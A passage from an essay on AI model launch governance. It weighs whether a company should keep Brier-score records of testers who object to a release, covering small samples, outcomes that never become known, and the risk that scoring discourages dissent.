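A company could abuse this arrangement by choosing a claim that is almost certain to survive. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people may set criteria too narrow to cover the important uncertainty. Haddad therefore has to agree to the thresholds before the results come in. If Haddad and the company can't agree, someone outside the launch team should set the thresholds, and ask for stronger evidence when the company could not withdraw the model afterwards.

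### Should a company keep score of its objectors?

If Haddad has been right before, the next hunch probably deserves more attention. The organisations above use a cruder test, which is to limit who can object. The IETF lets only area directors block, and Apache generally gives binding votes only to members of a project's management committee. NASA lets any team member dissent, but in its 2007 presentation it expected the person to be competent in the matter. If a company could measure an objector's track record, that would be a fairer guide than a job title.

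It would be better to ask each objector for a probability and score that than to count how often they were right, since a valuable tester may be wrong nine times out of ten. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the fault appeared and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A tester who is honest about having only a hunch does well under this method. If one in ten of a tester's concerns proves right, saying 10% every time gives an average score of 0.09, while saying 90% every time gives 0.73.

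However, most individuals raise too few concerns for their record to be much use. Suppose a tester raises five concerns in a year and none proves right. The chance of this is 59% if each concern has a 10% chance of being right, and 17% if each has a 30% chance, so it is only slight evidence against the tester. For twenty wrong concerns in a row, the figures would be 12% and less than 0.1%, but collecting that record would take four years, and the models would have changed completely by then.

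Some outcomes never become known. If the company delays a launch and changes the model, nobody can be sure what the original would have done. If it launches anyway and nothing seems to happen, the fault may have gone unnoticed. Whoever decides which concerns "proved right" therefore strongly influences the scores, and should not be the person whose launch the tester opposed.

The greater danger is that scoring will keep people quiet. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a watchdog group's report on the US government, found that many federal employees considered dissent channels a waste of time and feared retaliation for using them. It also found few public examples of a dissent changing a policy. A personal score would give such people one more reason to say nothing. The easiest way to protect a good score is to object only when the evidence is already strong, which is when a company least needs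 the help.

A company could reduce the pressure by asking every tester for a probability before every release. Nobody would then stand out for having a score, and testers who never worry would be scored too. Managers should not see individual results or use them in appraisals, and a poor record should never stop someone from raising a concern. The company should also score its decision owners, whose overrides already include an estimate of the chance that the objector is right.

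Serious faults would still be rare. If 5% of 40 releases a year went wrong, each tester would have about two faults a year to predict, which is too few to rank testers by. But their forecasts, pooled over several years, might show whether concerns about tone, for example, are right more often than the launch team assumes.
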